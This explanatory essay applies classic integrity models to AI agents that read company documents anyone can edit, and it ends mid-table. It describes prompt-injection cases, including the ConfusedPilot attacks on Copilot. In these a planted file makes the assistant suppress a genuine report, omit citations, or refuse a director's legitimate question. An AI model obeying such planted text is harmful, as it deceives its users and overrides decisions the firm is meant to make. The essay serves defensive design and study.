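# Integrity policies for AI agents that read documents any employee can edit

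## The integrity rules, and an agent that reads company documents

An integrity policy is a set of rules about which people, programs and data may change or influence which others. Computer scientists wrote the first formal ones in the 1970s for shared military computers, though bookkeepers had long used similar rules on paper. The subject matters again because companies now run AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop and can call tools to do things like read files, send messages or make payments. Such an agent reads shared folders, wikis, support tickets and chat, much of which any employee can edit, and then acts with permissions that most employees do not have.

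Suppose a manufacturer gives an agent the job of paying suppliers. An invoice for €18,400 arrives from its bearings supplier. The agent finds the supplier's bank details on a wiki page called "Supplier contacts" and sends the money to the account listed there. Every employee can edit that page, because people in the warehouse, in sales and in accounts all help to keep it current. Two days earlier, one of them replaced the account number. That employee is an insider, someone with legitimate access to the manufacturer's systems, though an outsider with a stolen employee password could have made the same edit.

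### How the page reaches the payment

Software sends the model a block of text containing the firm's standing instructions, the task and a description of each tool. The model replies with an answer or a tool call, such as a search for the supplier's bank details. The software runs the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, repeating until the model stops calling tools. One of these tools retrieves passages from company files that match a query, so content from the wiki page ends up in the same text as the instruction to pay invoices correctly.

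Prompt injection exploits this arrangement. Someone places text in data that an agent reads, and the model treats it as an instruction. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, separate a direct form, where the attacker's text arrives in the user's own prompt, from an indirect form, where it sits in an email, web page or file that the agent fetches. In their example, an agent stores an invoice on Monday that contains a malicious instruction and an attacker's account number, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay that invoice. They add that the account number alone can do the damage, because the agent can follow exactly the steps the user wanted and still send the money to the wrong place. The edited wiki page works the same way, and a filter that looks for suspicious commands would find none in its list of phone numbers and bank accounts.

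Security engineers call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy. It has more authority than its requester, who tricks it into using that authority for them. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had given its compiler a licence to write files in a system directory, where the compiler kept usage statistics. The billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let each user name a file for debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler held the licence, and the compiler wrote debugging text over the bills. The compiler had one authority from Tymshare and another from the user, and no way to specify which one to use for which file.

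Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. With these, whoever wants output written to a file gives the program a token that both identifies the file and carries the right to write to it. A user with no right to the billing file has no token to give. Capabilities only partly solve the purchasing agent's problem, because the colleague who edits the wiki never asks for anything in the payment system. They only supply an account number, and supplying a fact requires no token.

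### Integrity and confidentiality

Confidentiality concerns who may see data, and integrity concerns who may change it. Biba (1977), in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, a report written for the US Air Force, gave the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs need to read it, but military logistics depend on it in a national emergency. Everyone should be able to read it but almost nobody should be able to change it, and a single security level cannot express both. Biba therefore gave each item a second level, based on the damage that sabotage could do. An integrity label is a mark of this kind. It records how far the firm trusts the source of a piece of data, not how secret the data is. A supplier's bank details, for example, can have a high integrity label even though the supplier prints them on every invoice.

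Biba also separated direct threats from indirect ones, comparing the first to a knife attack and the second to poisoned food. A colleague who opened the payment system and typed in a new account number would be a direct threat, while the wiki edit is an indirect one. Access control lists, which specify who may read or edit a file, protect against direct threats. Biba wrote that they support no firm statement about indirect threats, because the people on a list can change from day to day and the list doesn't track where the file's contents came from. The manufacturer's lists would correctly show that the warehouse clerk may edit the page and that the agent may read it and make payments.

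### Two ways to stop the payment

Biba's model divides a computer system into subjects, which act, and objects, which hold information. Here the agent is a subject and the wiki page is an object. Write il(x) for the integrity level of x. The strict policy has three rules:

- A subject s may read an object o only if il(s) ≤ il(o). There is no reading from below.
- A subject s may modify an object o only if il(o) ≤ il(s). There is no writing above.
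- A subject s may call on another subject t only if il(t) ≤ il(s).

Under the first two rules, information can never end up somewhere more trusted than where it started, however many programs and files it passes through. If a program s reads file A and writes file B, then il(B) ≤ il(s) ≤ il(A). If another program then reads B and writes C, il(C) ≤ il(B), so C is no more trusted than A. Biba added that this holds only to the extent that someone has assigned the levels properly.

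In this example, anything that only the finance department can change is at level 2, and anything that any employee can change is at level 1. The payment system is at level 2, and the agent is too, because it could not use the payment system otherwise. The wiki page is at level 1, so under the strict policy the agent may not read it, and the false account number never reaches the agent.

The low-water-mark rule lets a program read less trusted data, but then lowers the program's trust level to that of the data. After s reads o, the new level of s is the smaller of il(s) and il(o). The rules on modifying and calling stay the same. An agent that reads the wiki therefore falls to level 1 and can no longer use a payment system at level 2. It can still write a note on another wiki page, or draft an email if the firm puts drafts at level 1. The rule blocks only consequential actions, which are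 tool calls with effects that matter, such as paying, sending, deleting or changing permissions.

Biba wrote that his own rule has "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice, since a program can disrupt its own work by reading the wrong thing, and the only recovery is to restart it. For the agent, that means a new session with an empty context. An agent that looks something up on the wiki can't make payments for the rest of that session.

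Biba also described a looser arrangement, the ring policy, in which integrity levels stay fixed and a subject may read anything. The system checks only direct modification, and each program has to validate whatever it reads. The payment goes through under this policy. A company that gives an agent a service account with read access to the wiki and write access to the payment system has set up something very close to the ring policy.

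Another variant blocks nothing but records each item's "current corruption level", the lowest level of any information that could have gone into it. This is close to what programmers now call taint tracking, where everything computed from untrusted data inherits its label. The manufacturer would still lose the €18,400, but an auditor could see afterwards that level 1 information may have gone into the payment.

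Both blocking policies stop the payment even though the account number on the wiki is usually right. A firm that wants to use such data needs a way to raise its integrity label. Doing this deliberately, after an authorised check, is called endorsement. A finance clerk endorses the number by ringing the supplier to confirm it and then entering it in a finance-only record. If the clerk copies the number across without ringing, its label still rises, and the software cannot detect that the check was skipped.

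Girrens and Wang measured how integrity rules affect a working agent. Their system makes the model write a complete plan before it reads anything, then checks the plan against confidentiality and integrity labels. They ran it on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted attacks. With the label checks on, the success rate of the attack they tested fell to zero. The share of tasks the agent completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because the integrity checks rejected plans that passed untrusted tool results into more trusted actions. Much ordinary work, such as paying an invoice, involves passing results this way.

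### How labels combine

A payment order draws on several sources, so a policy needs a rule for mixtures. Denning's (1976) *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* provides a general one. The model has a set of classes, a relation A → B that holds when information in class A may flow into class B, and an operator ⊕ that gives the class of anything computed from two inputs. Under modest assumptions these form a lattice, in which A ⊕ B is the single lowest class into which both A and B may flow.

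In Denning's examples, which concern secrecy, a result that mixes medical and financial records belongs to the class {medical, financial} and may flow only to places cleared for both. Integrity reverses the ordering. Trusted data may flow into less trusted places but not the reverse, so a mixture is only as trustworthy as its least trusted source. If a payment order takes its amount from a purchase order at level 2 and its account number from the wiki at level 1, the payment order is at level 1.

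Levels on a single scale are the simplest kind of lattice. The labels can also be sets, as in Denning's medical example, and a firm could use sets to keep the warehouse's data apart from the sales team's. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) uses a much coarser threat model, in which only the system prompt and the user's direct input are trusted. Everything else, including all retrieved documents and file contents, is untrusted. That is sensible for an agent that browses the web, but inside a company it gives the finance director's approved-supplier list the same level of trust as a page anyone can edit.

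The harder part of Denning's paper concerns influence that leaves no visible trace. After the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0", where b starts out nonzero, anyone who looks at b learns whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. Denning calls this an implicit flow. The same thing would happen if an agent checked a wiki page of approved suppliers before making a payment. If the agent took the amount and the account number from finance-only records, no value in the payment would come from the wiki, but whether the payment happened would still depend on it.

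Conventional programs have workable solutions to this problem. For example, Denning describes a machine design by Fenton that adds a condition's label to the running program when it enters a branch and removes the label when the branch ends. With a language model, however, any word in the context may have affected any word of the output, and no marker shows where a passage's influence ends. It is therefore safest to assume that whatever the model writes carries the combined label of everything it has read. Microsoft's FIDES system treats an agent's context this way.

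### What operating systems made of these rules

Engineers tried the low-water-mark rule on working computers long before language models existed. *LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) presented an add-on for the Linux kernel with two integrity levels. System programs, libraries and configuration files were high, and users' files, downloads and the network were low. A program that started high and read from a low file or a network connection dropped to low and stayed there. It could then no longer alter high files, even with full administrator rights. Fraser conceded that LOMAC could not distinguish a program that still worked properly after reading low data from one that an attacker had taken over, so it demoted both.

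The behaviour that had bothered Biba appeared in the early prototypes. Fraser (2000), in the mailing-list message *LWM*, describes an administrator at the high level who types a command that lists running processes and pipes the list into a second program, which displays it page by page. The first program reads some low-level system information and drops to low. The pipe is still high, so the kernel blocks the write, and the administrator sees an empty screen. Researchers at Stony Brook University call it self-revocation when a program loses privileges because of its own demotion and then fails in ways its programmers never planned for. An agent that has placed an order and then opens the wiki to look up a delivery address would likewise be unable to confirm or cancel the order.

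Fraser's fix treated all the programs in a pipeline as one subject and demoted them together. This worked for commands typed by hand but caused problems for some scheduled jobs. The Stony Brook group later designed a scheme that tracks the flow of information instead of grouping programs.

Other programs could not do their jobs under the rule. The system logger carries messages from low programs into a high log file. Another program rewrites network settings using information from a remote server, which is exactly what LOMAC was meant to prevent. Fraser put these on a short list of trusted programs that LOMAC never demoted, and added the remote login service so that administrators could still work from a distance. He acknowledged that LOMAC would not stop an attacker who took over a trusted program running at the high level. LOMAC also had a small endorsement tool that let an administrator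 copy a downloaded file into the high area, presumably after checking it by hand, and kept a log.

With those exceptions, LOMAC caused users little trouble. Building a Linux kernel took 3.1% longer with it. Fraser once reinstalled it on the workstation of his laboratory's chief scientist and forgot to tell him. The chief scientist, who wasn't using the machine much, didn't notice until Fraser mentioned it 11 days later.

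LOMAC was so unobtrusive because it drew only one boundary, between the operating system and everything else, roughly where Unix already separated the administrator from ordinary users. This matters for the wiki page because everything users wrote was low, and LOMAC did not protect one low file from another low program. An earlier version with three levels did protect some user files, but people had to open separate copies of their text editor for files at different levels, so Fraser dropped it. Shared directories were also awkward because LOMAC worked out a file's level from its location. The folder for temporary files held material from both high and low programs, so Fraser had to declare the whole folder low. A company wiki has the same problem, since a page's location reveals little about who wrote each line.

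Li, Mao and Chen (2007), in *Usable Mandatory Integrity Protection for Operating Systems*, developed the idea further. They also found that the basic rule was secure enough for their purposes but that many existing programs could not run under it. They replaced all-or-nothing trust with partial trust. Their remote login service, for example, kept its integrity level when it received network traffic but lost it if it read a low-integrity file. They found SELinux, a more precise alternative, daunting even for experts, with thousands of rules for a typical machine. FreeBSD 14.0 still included *MAC_LOMAC(4)* (2012), a manual page for a version of the LOMAC module.

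Microsoft brought integrity levels to many more people with Windows Vista in 2007. Windows gives programs and files a level, chiefly low, medium, high or system. By default, it stops a program from writing to a file at a higher level, but a medium program can read a low file and stay at medium. Internet Explorer's protected mode ran at low, so an attacker who took over the browser could not easily overwrite the user's documents or system files. This is effectively Biba's ring policy, and it was probably the only version that hundreds of millions of people would have tolerated. It does not protect an agent from a false account number in a document the agent is allowed to open.

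### Clark and Wilson's model for firms

All of these systems were designed to stop an attacker outside the machine, or at least outside the trusted group. In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney started instead with insiders, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. A business worries about fraud and error, and the people who can commit either are its own staff, whose job requires them to enter data. That October, government bodies and professional societies sponsored a three-day meeting in response to the paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

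Clark and Wilson took two ideas from bookkeeping. The first is the well-formed transaction, which means staff may change the books only through procedures that keep them consistent. The second is separation of duty, which means no one can complete a sensitive transaction alone.

The model divides data into two kinds. Constrained data items are the records whose integrity the firm has decided to protect, such as the ledger, the stock count and the list of approved suppliers. Unconstrained data items are everything else, including whatever someone types at a keyboard. A transformation procedure is a program that changes constrained items, and it must leave them valid if they were valid before it ran. An integrity verification procedure is a program that checks whether constrained items are valid at a given moment, for instance by comparing the ledger with a count of the shelves.

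Nine rules connect these parts. People carry out the certification rules by examining the programs and lists in advance:

- C1: Every verification procedure must correctly establish that the constrained items are valid when it runs.
- C2: Every transformation procedure must take constrained items from one valid state to another. The security officer lists which items each procedure may work on.
- C3: The list of who may run which procedure on which items must satisfy separation of duty.
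- C4: Every transformation procedure must write enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did.
- C5: A transformation procedure that accepts an unconstrained item must either turn it into a valid constrained item or reject it, whatever the item contains.

The computer applies the enforcement rules every time someone runs a program:

- E1: Only transformation procedures may change constrained items, and only the items listed for them under C2.
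- E2: The system keeps a list of triples, each made up of a user, a procedure and a set of items, and runs nothing that is not on it.
- E3: The system authenticates every user who tries to run a procedure.
- E4: Only someone with authority to certify a procedure may change the lists that govern it, and that person may not run it.

In the bearings example, a buyer issues a purchase order for 200 units at €92 each. A warehouse clerk counts the boxes on arrival and enters a delivery note, and an accounts clerk enters the supplier's invoice for €18,400. A fourth person runs the payment procedure, which compares the three records and blocks payment if the delivery note shows 180 units or the invoice shows a different price. Clark and Wilson used much the same sequence to explain what goes wrong if one person can perform every step. That person can order goods from a company that does not exist,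 record a delivery that never came and pay the invoice. The books still balance, so finding the fraud takes a verification procedure that checks the stock on the shelves. If a different person performs each step, several people would have to conspire to commit the fraud.

In the wiki case, the order, delivery and invoice records all agree. The supplier is real, delivered 200 bearings and is owed €18,400. Comparing the records checks quantities and prices but not the bank account. A firm that followed Clark and Wilson would make the account number a separate constrained item, in a supplier file that staff could change only through a two-person procedure. The purchasing agent bypassed that protection by taking the number from an unconstrained page.

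An agent also makes the lists less reliable. Rule E2 requires a user for every action, but at least two people contributed to the payment: whoever gave the agent its task and whoever edited the page. Only the first would appear in the triple. The agent weakens separation of duty even more. If one agent drafts the order, records the delivery, matches the invoice and releases the payment, four employees may each have asked for one step, and the list will appear to satisfy C3. But a colleague whose text can steer the agent can influence all four steps.

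### Certifying a program that reads anything

A language model fits rule C5 worst. Biba's strict rules provide no way to raise data to a higher integrity level. Clark and Wilson knew that data has to enter the books from somewhere, so they allowed for a program that takes unchecked input and decides whether to accept it. But C5 requires that program to behave correctly for every possible input and to reject anything it cannot convert into a valid record.

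A conventional input-checking program can meet that demand. For example, a program that accepts a bank account number can test its length, recompute the check digits, look the number up in the list of approved accounts, and refuse everything else. The code might be about a page long, and an examiner can read it and confirm that, for every possible input, the program either accepts an approved account number or refuses the input.

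Nobody can read a language model that way, and models also have trouble separating instructions from data. Narisetty and colleagues compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers solved that by fixing the structure of the command before inserting the user's text, which works because the database language has a grammar that separates commands from values. Ordinary prose has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and others in which models did not separate instructions from data well enough for practical use, and neither prompting nor further training reliably fixed this.

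Testing cannot fill the gap, because a test measures a success rate and C5 covers every value. Narisetty and colleagues report Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, against an attacker who adapts to its defences in coding tasks. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Newer models may well do better, and a lower rate is useful, but it would still not be a certificate under C5, especially against a colleague who can edit the page repeatedly.

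The second half of C5 requires valid output, which is hard for a model to produce even when nobody is attacking it. To certify a procedure, the examiner needs a definition of a correct result. For "find this supplier's bank details in our documents", the correct result is the supplier's real account number, which the documents may not contain. If the number in the wiki is wrong, a model that ignores every injected instruction and copies the number accurately still produces a false record.

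The model does allow the firm to treat everything the agent writes as unconstrained data, like a form filled in by a stranger, and put a small conventional program between the agent and the ledger. That program then needs certifying instead of the agent, and its approval is the endorsement. The protection depends on what the program checks. If the colleague put their own bank account number on the wiki, it will have the right length and correct check digits. The program will stop the payment only if it compares the number with a record the colleague cannot write to, or holds the payment until a second person has rung the supplier.

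## Insider cases: who puts false data into company systems

Before a firm can check an agent's payments against a trusted record, it has to decide whose entries to trust. Past crimes by employees provide some evidence, much of it from CERT, a security research programme at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that has studied insider crime with the US Secret Service. The CERT cases are older than AI agents, but many involve employees falsifying records that other people relied on.

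### Fraud through ordinary access

CERT's early work drew on 150 cases in US critical infrastructure sectors between 1996 and 2002, according to its *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats*. The researchers found cases in public reports and in the Secret Service's computer fraud investigations. They then looked at each insider's online and offline behaviour and communications before and during the crime (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, *Insider Threat Study*, 2005).

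A 2004 study of banking and finance begins with two credit union employees whose job included updating credit reports. In the autumn of 1996, they began falsifying those reports for money, causing more than $215,000 in fraud losses (CU Times, 2004).

Neither employee had to break into anything. Under Clark and Wilson's rules, each change would have counted as an authorised user running an authorised procedure on a record that the procedure was allowed to change. The altered reports would also have kept the highest integrity label available, because only authorised staff could edit them, so an AI agent approving loans from them would have relied on false data. To find the fraud, someone would have had to compare the reports with a source the two employees didn't control, such as the lenders' repayment records.

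According to CU Times, most of the incidents in the banking study needed little technical skill. The damage could still be large. *Insider Threat Study* describes a trader who, contrary to appearances, lost his bank over $600 million. In another case, from March 2002, a logic bomb (malicious code that runs at a set time or after a set event) deleted 10 billion files at an international financial company and affected more than 1,300 servers. Text written for an agent can also have a delayed effect. A false instruction about year-end payments does nothing until someone gives the agent a year-end task, and by then the person who wrote it may have left the firm.

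In 2012, CERT published another *Insider Threat Study* of financial fraud, by Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues. It covered 80 cases from 2005 to 2012, according to Help Net Security's *Insider threat in financial services sector*. On average, the insiders had been in their jobs for more than five years before they began the fraud, long after most probation periods would have ended, and their employers took nearly three more years to detect it.

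The typical offender was an experienced, mid-level employee, and a SecurityWeek article was headlined *Managers, Accountants More Likely to Commit Insider Fraud in Financial Sector*. Managers' schemes tended to last twice as long as other employees', according to Randall Trzeciak, who led CERT's technical work on insiders (G5 Cyber Security, *Insider Fraud*). The same summary describes the crimes as low-tech, relying on what the insiders knew and could access.

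The false edit to the wiki page would probably not last three years, because the bearings supplier would soon ask where its €18,400 was. A false entry for an invented supplier could last much longer, since no real company would be missing a payment. If the agent paid that supplier €1,000 a month, the manufacturer would lose €32,000 in 32 months. Any spending summary or budget the agent prepared from those payments would also be wrong, and other staff might copy its figures into their own documents.

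### Sabotage and former employees

CERT's study of sabotage, by Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005), covers 49 incidents. Most insiders in these cases were former employees with a grievance, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2005), and most acted after something had gone wrong at work. Almost all had received administrator or other privileged access when they were hired, as FCW's *Revenge of the nerds* (2005) reported.

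The difference in access arises partly because the researchers studied damage to computer systems, and in the 1990s an employee usually needed a high level of access to do much damage. The Secret Service was also unlikely to investigate a clerk who spoiled a shared document. But if an agent can delete files or change permissions, a clerk who can only edit a page the agent reads may be able to cause damage that once required an administrator's password. The 2005 study may therefore make ordinary write access look safer than it is today.

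Former employees are also a risk. Dawn Cappelli of CERT said that some organisations never disabled the access of people they had dismissed, while others tried but missed a gap. Closing an account stops new edits but doesn't remove old ones. If an angry administrator changes a wiki page on their last afternoon, it will still look like a staff member's work unless somebody reviews it.

### Why caught offenders are a poor guide to everyone else

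All these studies start from crimes that somebody discovered, so they leave out fraud that is still running undetected. Firms may also keep an incident quiet because they fear bad publicity or legal liability, or because they think it too small for criminal charges, as CU Times noted. Public reports and Secret Service files therefore probably overrepresent large, provable crimes. The average of nearly three years covers only schemes that were eventually caught, and nobody knows how long undetected schemes last.

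The same problem affects SecurityWeek's claim that managers and accountants are "more likely" to commit fraud. The 80 cases can show what jobs known offenders held, but a likelihood also depends on how many people hold those jobs. Suppose managers commit half of the frauds in a sample. Their rate is the same as other employees' if they make up half the workforce, but nine times as high if they make up a tenth of it. Even if managers do commit fraud at a higher rate, the reason could be better access to money and records rather than less honesty.

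The studies show only that people in certain jobs have abused certain kinds of access. They did not sample the wiki pages, tickets or shared folders an agent might read and check how many contained deliberate falsehoods. The manufacturer therefore cannot use the studies to estimate how likely it is that a supplier's bank details are false, even if it knows that a warehouse clerk wrote them.

### Malice, mistakes and stolen accounts today

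Two recent sources have much larger samples. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) groups breaches by how they happened. For the *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* survey, the Ponemon Institute (2026) asked organisations what insider incidents cost them. DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, sponsored the survey. It covers 354 organisations and 7,490 incidents. Its definition of insiders includes outsiders who use employees' stolen credentials, which makes sense here because an agent cannot tell who is typing.

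| Cause | Share of breaches in Verizon's data | Average yearly cost per organisation in the Ponemon survey |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malice | 3% (privilege misuse) | $4.7 million |
| Carelessness | 8% (miscellaneous errors) | $10.3 million |
| Stolen accounts | 13% (credential abuse as a way in) | $4.5 million |

The 13% comes from Insurance Journal's (2026) account of Verizon's findings, and the costs come from Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem*. The percentages shouldn't be added together, because privilege misuse and errors are types of breach, while credential abuse is a way of getting in that overlaps with those types.

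Insiders of any kind were involved in 12% of the breaches, down from 18% a year earlier, according to the security company SpyCloud. That is close to the combined 11% for misuse and errors, which suggests that most of these insiders made a mistake. The Ponemon survey results are similar, working out at about 21 incidents per organisation, of which Help Net Security attributes 13.8 to negligent or mistaken employees.

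Privilege misuse fell from 8% of breaches in Verizon's 2024 report to 7% in 2025 and 3% in 2026. The drop may reflect growth in outside attacks rather than more honest employees. Over the same period, the share for system intrusion, mostly by outside hackers, rose from 36% to 61%. The latest report also covers more than 22,000 breaches, the most in any edition, according to SpyCloud. If employees caused the same number of breaches while outside attacks doubled, the employees' share would fall by nearly half.

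Verizon also reserves the word "breach" for confidentiality failures, in which data is exposed to someone who should not have it. Replacing a supplier's account number exposes no data, so these figures might not include an edit like the one on the manufacturer's wiki, even if it cost the firm a lot of money.

The Ponemon survey also doesn't show how common insider incidents are, because every organisation in it had suffered at least one in the past year. Its averages reveal little about individual employees without the number of staff, since 13.8 careless incidents a year would be one for every 145 people in a firm of 2,000 but one for every 5,000 or so in a firm of 70,000. The cost figures come from interviews with IT and security staff, and published versions of them don't always agree. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* puts malicious incidents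 at 27% of the total cost, but their $4.7 million is 24% of the $19.5 million total.

Distinguishing between causes still helps in designing a check. Phoning the supplier, for example, would catch a false account number whether a dishonest clerk planted it or a tired one swapped two digits. It would also catch a false number entered by an outsider using the clerk's stolen password, provided the finance department did not take the phone number from the same wiki page.

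### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. They took over one engineer's computer, then two others with help from one of Binance's own AI tools. The FBI blamed a North Korean group. North Korea denies the accusation.

Binance published an account of the attack on 3 November, and *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes it at length. Binance's account calls the three employees Engineers A, B and C. Engineers A and C worked on the wallets, the systems that hold and send the exchange's cryptocurrency.

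In June, Engineer A clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program developers use to install software on Apple computers. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned what Engineer A's job was and who their colleagues were.

Engineer B was looking for a new job. In September, someone posing as a project director contacted Engineer B through a genuine recruitment site. A supposed HR representative held the first interview and shared a social media account with personal photos and videos to build trust. Near the end of the second interview, the interviewer told Engineer B to download an "assignment" onto their work computer. The code ran during setup and replaced part of a legitimate developer tool with a malicious version. The attackers could then send commands to the computer,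 and its security software did not detect them.

On 20 October they used the internal AI tool, through Engineer B's computer, to break into the computers of Engineers A and C. They found a token on Engineer A's computer that let its holder deploy containers, which are packages of software that run on a company's servers. Nine days later they logged on to Engineer C's computer, used the credentials stolen from Engineer A to deploy a container, and ran a script that launched the theft.

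Five of Binance's internet-connected wallets sent 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, in four minutes. Unauthorised transfers continued for nearly four hours, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). Binance investigated after an internal alert about large transfers, but suspending withdrawals did not stop every transfer. In its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, Binance had reported no evidence that any of the wallets' private keys had leaked. The attackers did not need the keys, because they had reached a service that could submit withdrawals.

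### What the AI tool did

The attackers could have used the AI tool in at least two ways. They might have typed requests into it from Engineer B's computer and had it run commands or fetch credentials. If the tool had wider access than Engineer B, it would have been a confused deputy. Alternatively, they might have used prompt injection, planting text or code that the tool later read while working for Engineers A and C.

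Labels on data could help only in the second case. If Engineer B's account had a lower integrity level and the tool followed a low-water-mark rule, the tool could not have run commands on the wallet engineers' computers after reading the planted text. In the first case, there might have been no suspicious document to label, only a request from a user who had logged in properly. The defence there would be to limit what the tool could do for Engineer B, for example with Biba's rule that a less trusted subject may not call a more trusted one.

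Published accounts do not establish which of these happened. Binance's list of the attackers' techniques includes "compromised internal AI tooling", which could describe either. AsiaOne reports only that the attackers used the tool together with the compromised computer. Muncaster notes that Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, but a firm would probably do that whether the tool had too much access or was hit by a prompt injection. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, writes at one point that the hackers used the tool to take control of the wallets. In the same article's timeline, the tool led only to the two wallet developers' systems, and stolen credentials led to the wallets.

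Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the AI tool was the only new element in the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. None of those steps needed an AI model. The theft is strong evidence that outsiders can gain an insider's access, but not yet evidence that planted text can steer a company's agent into a theft this large.

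The Binance attack exposes a weakness in separation-of-duty rules that only check for approvals from different accounts. These rules are meant to require several people, but by late October one group of attackers controlled three engineers' computers. The final step used one engineer's machine and another's credentials. If Binance had required two engineers to approve the deployment, and had accepted approvals from their usual computers, the attackers might have been able to supply both. A phone call to the second engineer would have been harder to fake.

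### Trusting writers by job or rank

The manufacturer's two-level scheme is reasonable because only the finance department can edit level 2, which greatly reduces the number of people who could have planted a false account number. But the fraud cases mostly involve people with legitimate access to valuable records, so the finance records probably need their own checks. An accounts clerk who can add a supplier without a second person's approval can do more harm through the level 2 record than a warehouse worker can through the wiki, especially if the agent pays the accounts listed in level 2 without asking anyone.

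Giving a manager's document more weight than a clerk's is a poor substitute for these checks. CERT's evidence gives no reason to think that managers are more honest, and their frauds tended to last longer. A manager's approval should count when the firm has given that manager authority over the decision. For example, an agent paying a supplier should give a sales director's note about the supplier's bank account no more weight than a warehouse clerk's.

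The label "inside the company" is even weaker, because it covers the credit union employees, the administrator with a grievance, the clerk who mistypes a number and an outsider at Engineer B's keyboard. Labeling each edit with the account that made it is more useful, although it can't identify the person typing. The Security Alliance, a cryptocurrency security group, dates the intruder's access to September, about eight weeks before the theft, according to EconoTimes' *SEAL Dates Binance Intrusion to September, About Eight Weeks Before Breach* (2026). Any page the attackers had edited from Engineer B's computer in those weeks would have carried Engineer B's name.

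A firm therefore needs to be able to lower a label after the fact. Once it learns that an unauthorized person had been using an account since a certain date, it should be able to find everything written from that account since then and anything an agent derived from it. Changing the password, as Binance did for Engineer A in June, does not identify that data. The firm would need a record of who wrote each piece of data and what it came from (its provenance), and would have to keep that record for years if frauds go undetected for as long as CERT found.

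The date may also be hard to establish. Segal points out that an employee who ran a fake recruiter's code on a work laptop has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to a job search. He suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who comes forward. Until the employee reports it, the firm's agents will keep treating the intruder's edits as if a colleague had made them.

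## ConfusedPilot: one employee's document changes what Copilot tells another

In 2024, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin tested whether one employee could mislead another through Microsoft 365 Copilot using only a shared file. Copilot is an AI assistant that answers questions from a company's files, emails and meeting transcripts. Nearly 70% of the Fortune 500 and more than a million companies now use it, according to *AI in the Enterprise* (2026). Mohit Tiwari, who supervised the research, also runs Symmetry Systems, a data security company. By October 2024 the company was selling protection against the attack, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Symmetry Systems enhances Data+AI Security Suite with ConfusedPilot protection* (2024).

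*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo et al., 2024) illustrates the attack with three employees of an invented firm. Alice, a regional sales manager, writes a sales report each season. Bob, the executive sales director, asks Copilot about sales and decides where to expand. Eve, a saleswoman in Alice's division, wants the firm to pull out of the region but has no say in those decisions. She can save a file on the shared drive and give Bob access to it, but she can't alter his question or the model, and she doesn't change Alice's report. Copilot is the confused deputy because Bob trusts its answers and would not take the same advice from Eve.

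### A false report on its own

Alice's report on fleece jackets gives fourth-quarter revenue of $11.1 million, $14.1 million and $25.3 million in three areas, all up on the previous quarter, and describes plans to expand into a fourth. Eve writes a near copy that gives revenue of $1.1 million, $4.1 million and $5.3 million in the same three areas, all down, and concludes that the firm should close its sales operations there.

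When Bob asked about jacket sales, Copilot described both reports, named their authors and linked to both files. RoyChowdhury and colleagues call this a failed attack. They assume Bob would suspect one of the reports and somebody would then question Eve's, but they did not test how real managers react.

The Copilot answer printed in the paper combines Alice's dollar amounts with Eve's percentages, and its two links are swapped, so the passage based on Eve's report links to Alice's file. These may be mistakes in the write-up. If Copilot did swap the links, a director who clicked through to check Eve's claims would have opened the wrong document.

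### Adding instructions to the file

Eve then added a sentence claiming that her report took priority over all others. Copilot gave Bob only her version, whether the sentence came at the beginning, middle or end of the file. Copilot had still found Alice's report and sent the model passages from both files, but the model left Alice's out of its answer.

This answer still named Eve and linked to her file, so Bob could have checked who wrote it. Eve's next version also asked Copilot not to cite the file, supposedly for privacy. Copilot then repeated the false trend without a source. Bob could believe it, or reject every answer without a citation and lose much of the benefit of Copilot.

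In another version, Eve described the contents as confidential. Copilot then refused to answer Bob's question, citing security policy, even though he had access to Alice's genuine report. A junior employee could therefore stop Copilot from answering a director's questions on a whole topic.

All of these additions concern how far to trust the file, whether to name its author, and who may see it. In Biba's model, the firm decides these things and records its decisions outside the data. Copilot instead took them from the text of the file, so anyone who could write to the file could make those decisions.

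Removing every instruction from retrieved files would not be a good fix. RoyChowdhury and colleagues point out that a user may ask for a summary written according to a company tutorial, which requires the model to follow the tutorial's instructions.

### What the timings measure

The researchers filled a drive on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing company files, with documents made from HotpotQA, a public question-answering dataset. They then added genuine and false files on a topic, repeatedly asked Copilot the same question, and recorded how long the answer took to change.

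| Instruction in the false files | 1 false file, 100 genuine | 5 false files, 500 genuine |
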